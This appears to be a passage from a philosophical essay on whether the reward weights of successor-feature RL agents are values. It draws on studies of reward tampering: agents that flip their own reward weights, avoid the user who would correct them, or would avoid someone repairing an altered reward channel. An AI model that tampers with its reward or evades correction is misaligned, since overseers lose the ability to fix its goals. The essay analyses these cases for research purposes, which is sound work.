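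A defender of the premise can reply that ignorance isn't a preference. The agent dislikes thorns but is wrong about where they are, like a person who hates mushrooms and orders a soup without knowing it contains them. This seems right, and experience can confirm it. If the ignorant agent learns its successor features with the simplest rule and a learning rate of 0.1, nine walks into the thorn raise the thorn prediction for Left to just over 0.2. Left is then worth slightly less than 0.9, so the agent goes Right on its next visit. The indifferent agent never switches. But if a designer had prevented ψ from ever learning about thorns, the two agents would always behave alike at this junction, and it would be much less clear what the weight of −0.5 meant.

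The reply fails for some preferences hidden in ψ, such as patience. Because ψ is a discounted sum, the discount factor is part of ψ, not w. With the weights (1, 1, −0.5) and accurate predictions, Left is worth 1 − 0.5γ and Right is worth γ, so Right is better only if γ is above about 0.67. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 waits for the water, while one with 0.5 takes the apple now and the thorn afterwards. The two agents have the same weights and know the same facts about the junction, but they differ in how much they care about later events, which most people would call a difference in what they value.

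Old tasks can also leave preferences in ψ, as with the stored policy that walked past the side door into the thorn. In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) construct two tasks with different rewards. The best action in one state changes between the tasks, which also changes the correct successor features in an earlier state. The old successor features still make predictions for an agent that acts on its old preferences.

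Lehnert and colleagues also tested the problem on a 10 × 10 grid, using an agent with a single set of successor features. It adapted quickly when the goal moved by one square. When the goal moved between the four corners and the agent went back to exploring at random after each change, it averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for ordinary value learning. But when it made 30% of its moves at random throughout, it learned the first task and then failed on the others until a similar one came up again. The agent also held on to its first reward function, so this failure may not be due to ψ alone. Storing several policies, as Barreto and colleagues do, reduces the problem, but each stored ψ is still specific to the task that produced it.

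Other parts of an agent can also act as preferences. A rule that forbids going Left would keep the agent away from apples whatever their weight in w, and the rule would not appear in w.

### A standard or a record of the signal

When an agent estimates w from its rewards, w is a record of the signal it received. The agent also uses w to judge what to do next, so w looks like a standard too. The difference between a record and a standard matters when the signal is faulty.

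Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can interfere with their own reward process. Their main example is a grid where an agent can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The reward at each step is

R = θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

The reward is an inner product of two features and two weights. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended weights are 1 and −1, but the initial weights reward rocks instead. The agent can correct them by visiting the user's square. Two other squares hold the weights, and stepping on one flips its weight between −1 and 1.

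What the agent does depends on which weights it uses to judge the future. Everitt and colleagues work out the best behaviour for several designs:

| How the agent judges a future state | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the weights that will be in force then | Sets both weights to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present weights, knowing that later weights will steer its later actions | Avoids the user and the weight squares, and collects rocks |
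| By its present weights, ignoring how later weights will steer its actions | Doesn't avoid the user or tamper with the weights, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| By the user's true weights, which it tries to learn | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

A standard reinforcement-learning agent evaluates each future outcome with the weights it will have at that time, so it may gain by changing them. An agent that evaluates all future outcomes with its present weights doesn't have this reason to change them. If its present weights give rocks a negative value, it rates a future full of rocks as bad, however high that future would score under the altered weights.

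A successor-feature agent that scores its actions with ψ · w applies its present weights to every future step, since w can be factored out of the sum only if it stays fixed. Whether the agent would protect those weights seems to depend on ψ. If ψ describes a fixed stored policy, the predictions leave out the effect of new weights on later behaviour, and the agent has no reason to avoid the user. If the agent learned ψ from its own behaviour, including its behaviour after earlier corrections, the predictions could include this effect. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar difference among ordinary value learners. Some that learn the values of their own behaviour may take such changes into account, while some that learn about the best policy, regardless of how they currently behave, may ignore them.

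An agent that judges its options by its present weights can still end up corrupting its reward if those weights follow the reward signal. Suppose the junction has a button that sends a reward of 10 whenever the agent presses it, and pressing it is a feature with a weight of 0. The agent won't press the button for the reward, but it may press it by accident. If it is still correcting its weights at a learning rate of 0.1, one press raises the button's weight to 1. Pressing is then worth more to the agent than going Left, which is worth 0.55, so it starts to choose the button, although it never planned to corrupt its reward. Further presses move the weight towards 10.

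Two further gaps remain. The first arises when the reward itself is used as a feature, an option Barreto and colleagues mention. With a weight of 1 on that feature, the agent's present standard is "more reward", so tampering is attractive even if the agent judges every future by its present weights. Everitt and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the reward for a state doesn't depend on the weights in force when the agent gets there. The second gap is in the sensors. An agent that holds a picture of an apple in front of its camera may register an apple without having one, and it would then be rewarded for the trick even if the apple weight were fixed. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with its own solutions.

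### Is reward what trained agents pursue?

The button case bears on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning produces agents that care mainly about reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it generally won't. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. In his view, reward mostly acts on an agent by strengthening whatever led up to it. An agent that gets a reward each time it puts trash in a bin becomes more disposed to put trash in bins. This process doesn't require the agent to think about the reward, so the agent has no particular reason to seize the button that delivers it.

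Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that value reward, because training selects equally for everything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it. He also considers proofs that certain learning methods find the policy with the highest reward. The proofs assume thorough exploration, and a real-world agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

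The first commenter on the essay agrees that learned policies are probably not purely optimising anything, but doubts the particular departures from optimisation that Turner describes, because training searches for policies that earn a lot of reward. Others have pointed out that if an agent plans by maximising a reward function, it seems fair to call reward its target. Turner has since added that the essay is about a family of methods that adjust a policy directly. He has also withdrawn one of his arguments, because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen their pursuit of it.

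Keeping the apples at the junction but removing their reward tests whether a successor-feature agent is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. An agent with weights frozen at (1, 0.5, −0.5) keeps going Left for the apples, so it isn't one. If the agent is still updating its weights at a learning rate of 0.1, the apple weight falls to 0.81 after two unrewarded apples. Left is then worth 0.36 and Right 0.45, so the agent goes Right, following the reward even though none of its features represents reward.

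The answer depends on whether learning continues. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states that an agent acts to bring about from the success metric that shapes the agent. The two can differ after training stops, because the agent still acts but nothing adjusts its targets. An agent that never stops learning, like a person, acts on its targets while learning adjusts them. If the weights are frozen, w is a standard that the agent applies however the reward signal changes. If regression is still updating w, it is a standard for the next action, but over any longer period it is a record of the reward signal.

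### Whether steering is enough for valuing

If the first four premises hold, functionalists can argue for the fifth. They define a mental state by the role it plays in a system. A desire combines with beliefs about what will happen to produce action, and w combines with ψ to produce the agent's actions. The same apple weight also guides the agent at every junction, even when the layout changes. If valuing apples involves nothing more than this, the agent values apples.

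Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder identify desires with states of the system that drives reward-based learning. On their theory, to desire an apple is to represent it as a reward. Desires typically cause actions, they say, but steering action isn't enough to make a state a desire. This seems to count against calling w a desire in the four-room agent, where the rewards come from outside and the agent fits w to them afterwards. There, w looks more like a belief about what is rewarding. The training of behaviour foundation models fits the theory better, because the policy learns from φ · z as its reward.

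In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues for an account of goals based on a system's history. On this account, a system is an agent only if it learns to produce some of its outputs through a process that is sensitive to how they help bring about good results later. An image classifier fails this test because its outputs don't affect its later inputs. A reinforcement learner that plays video games passes because it learns to make moves whose benefits come only later. A system doesn't qualify by planning with a model that a programmer supplied, or by learning to copy a reinforcement learner's behaviour through supervised learning, even if the copy is perfect.

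If Butlin is right, inspecting ψ and w could not establish that an agent has goals. Someone could type both into a file, and the resulting system would choose exactly as a trained agent does without having any goals in his sense. On his account, a reinforcement learner's actions are explained by their contribution to greater reward over time, so greater reward is the goal, and a weight on apples would be something the agent learned in the service of it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Turner, because Butlin is asking what standard an agent's actions are subject to, which he explicitly distinguishes from having a goal in mind.

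In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) suggests that artificial agents that use a model to search forward through possible futures can act for reasons, which is a more demanding kind of agency. A successor-feature agent looks up stored predictions instead, so it wouldn't qualify on that ground, even though its predictions describe the consequences of each action in some detail.

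In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk about experiences that feel good or bad, Butlin asks what makes a state an evaluation. He contrasts evaluation with the case of a person who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning, without necessarily regarding anything as good or bad. A policy network that sends an agent Left without using w may be similar. Butlin also thinks that the action values of a system that plays video games are more like feelings of motivation, because they are the end result of evaluating an action and the system doesn't go on to reason with them. This objection doesn't apply to reward weights, which come earlier in the process. They would still fall short of the experiences he is discussing, which must also be conscious.

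The deflationary view is that w describes only a task. Barreto and colleagues take this view in part of their paper, and Carvalho and colleagues describe an agent that checks its stored predictions against "its task (specified by the reward function)". A courier's delivery list determines the courier's route, but nobody would read it to find out what the courier cares about. The functionalist can answer that the list influences the courier only because the courier has other desires, such as earning a living. A successor-feature agent may have no such desires, which would make its weights the best candidate for its values. But a deflationist can accept this and conclude that the agent has no values at all.

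An agent's resistance to having its weights changed seems to be more a sign of foresight than of valuing. People usually resist attempts to change what they care about most, while a courier accepts a new list without complaint, so resistance might seem to show that an agent has values. By that test, the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid that avoids the user has values, and the one that lets the user correct it doesn't. Yet both agents judge every outcome by their present weights, and they differ only in that the first one predicts how new weights would change its later behaviour.

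Even if w contains values, they may not be things the agent values for their own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Suppose a designer wants the agent to drink, and gives a weight of 0.3 to each step it spends at the stream because agents at streams usually drink. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing there forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, so an agent that loses this reward by drinking and leaving may never drink. The agent treats being at the stream as an end, though the designer saw it as a means, and the weight is 0.3 in both cases.

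### Four cases

The premises come apart in practice, as four cases show:

| Case | Causes the choices | Fixed meaning | Nothing else carries preferences | Own standard | Enough for valuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty animal | Probably | Roughly | No | Yes | Plausible |
| Robot arm with a given w | Yes | Yes | No | Only as an instruction | Doubtful |
| Weights from coin-and-exit data | Yes | Yes | No | Only as an estimate | Doubtful |
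| Altered signal | Yes | Yes | No | Only if learning has stopped | Disputed |

The third premise fails in every row because any agent that discounts the future has a preference about time that isn't in w.

The case for values is strongest for **the thirsty animal**. In the salt experiment that Millidge and colleagues model, the researchers in effect changed the rats' weights by creating a need for salt, and the rats' behaviour changed at once. The weights come from the animal's own body, and drinking serves that body. But it isn't obvious that the weights are desires. Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, denies that hunger is one, and the same might apply to thirst. People also value things in several ways at once. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, distinguishes our desires and preferences from the reward functions we may have as reinforcement learners. A person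 on a hunger strike has a strong need for food and a stronger commitment to not eating, and a vector of bodily needs would contain only the need for food.

**The robot arm** has the easiest vector of the four to read, with a 1 for its current target, and changing the vector would send the arm to another target. The deflationary view is also most convincing here. If the researchers move the 1 to a different entry every minute, a functionalist has to say that the arm gains and loses a value every minute. That position is coherent, but "the arm's current instruction is target 3" explains everything the arm does and assumes less.

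The agent that learned from coins at exits has weights of about 0.48 on both coins and exits, because the ridge penalty splits the weight evenly between them. These weights affect its behaviour, since it would walk towards a lone coin if nothing better were available. But a single lone coin that gave no reward would lower the coin weight to 0.31 and raise the exit weight to 0.63. Because one observation can shift the coin weight by a third, the weight is easier to understand as a guess about what gives reward than as a liking for coins. If training stopped before that observation, the agent would keep pursuing lone coins just as strongly indefinitely, and the weight would be harder to call a guess.

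**The agent with an altered signal** starts with the usual weights, (1, 0.5, −0.5). Then someone changes the reward channel so that a thorn gives a reward of 1. If the agent has stopped learning, its thorn weight stays at −0.5 and it still avoids thorns where it can. If it is still correcting its weights, at a learning rate of 0.1, the thorn weight becomes positive after four thorns. The new weight accurately reflects the altered signal, but it misdescribes the task the designer had in mind. The agent now uses this weight to judge its options, including whether to let somebody repair the channel. If it can foresee how a repair would change its behaviour, it has the same reason to avoid the repairer as the rock-collecting agent has to avoid the user.
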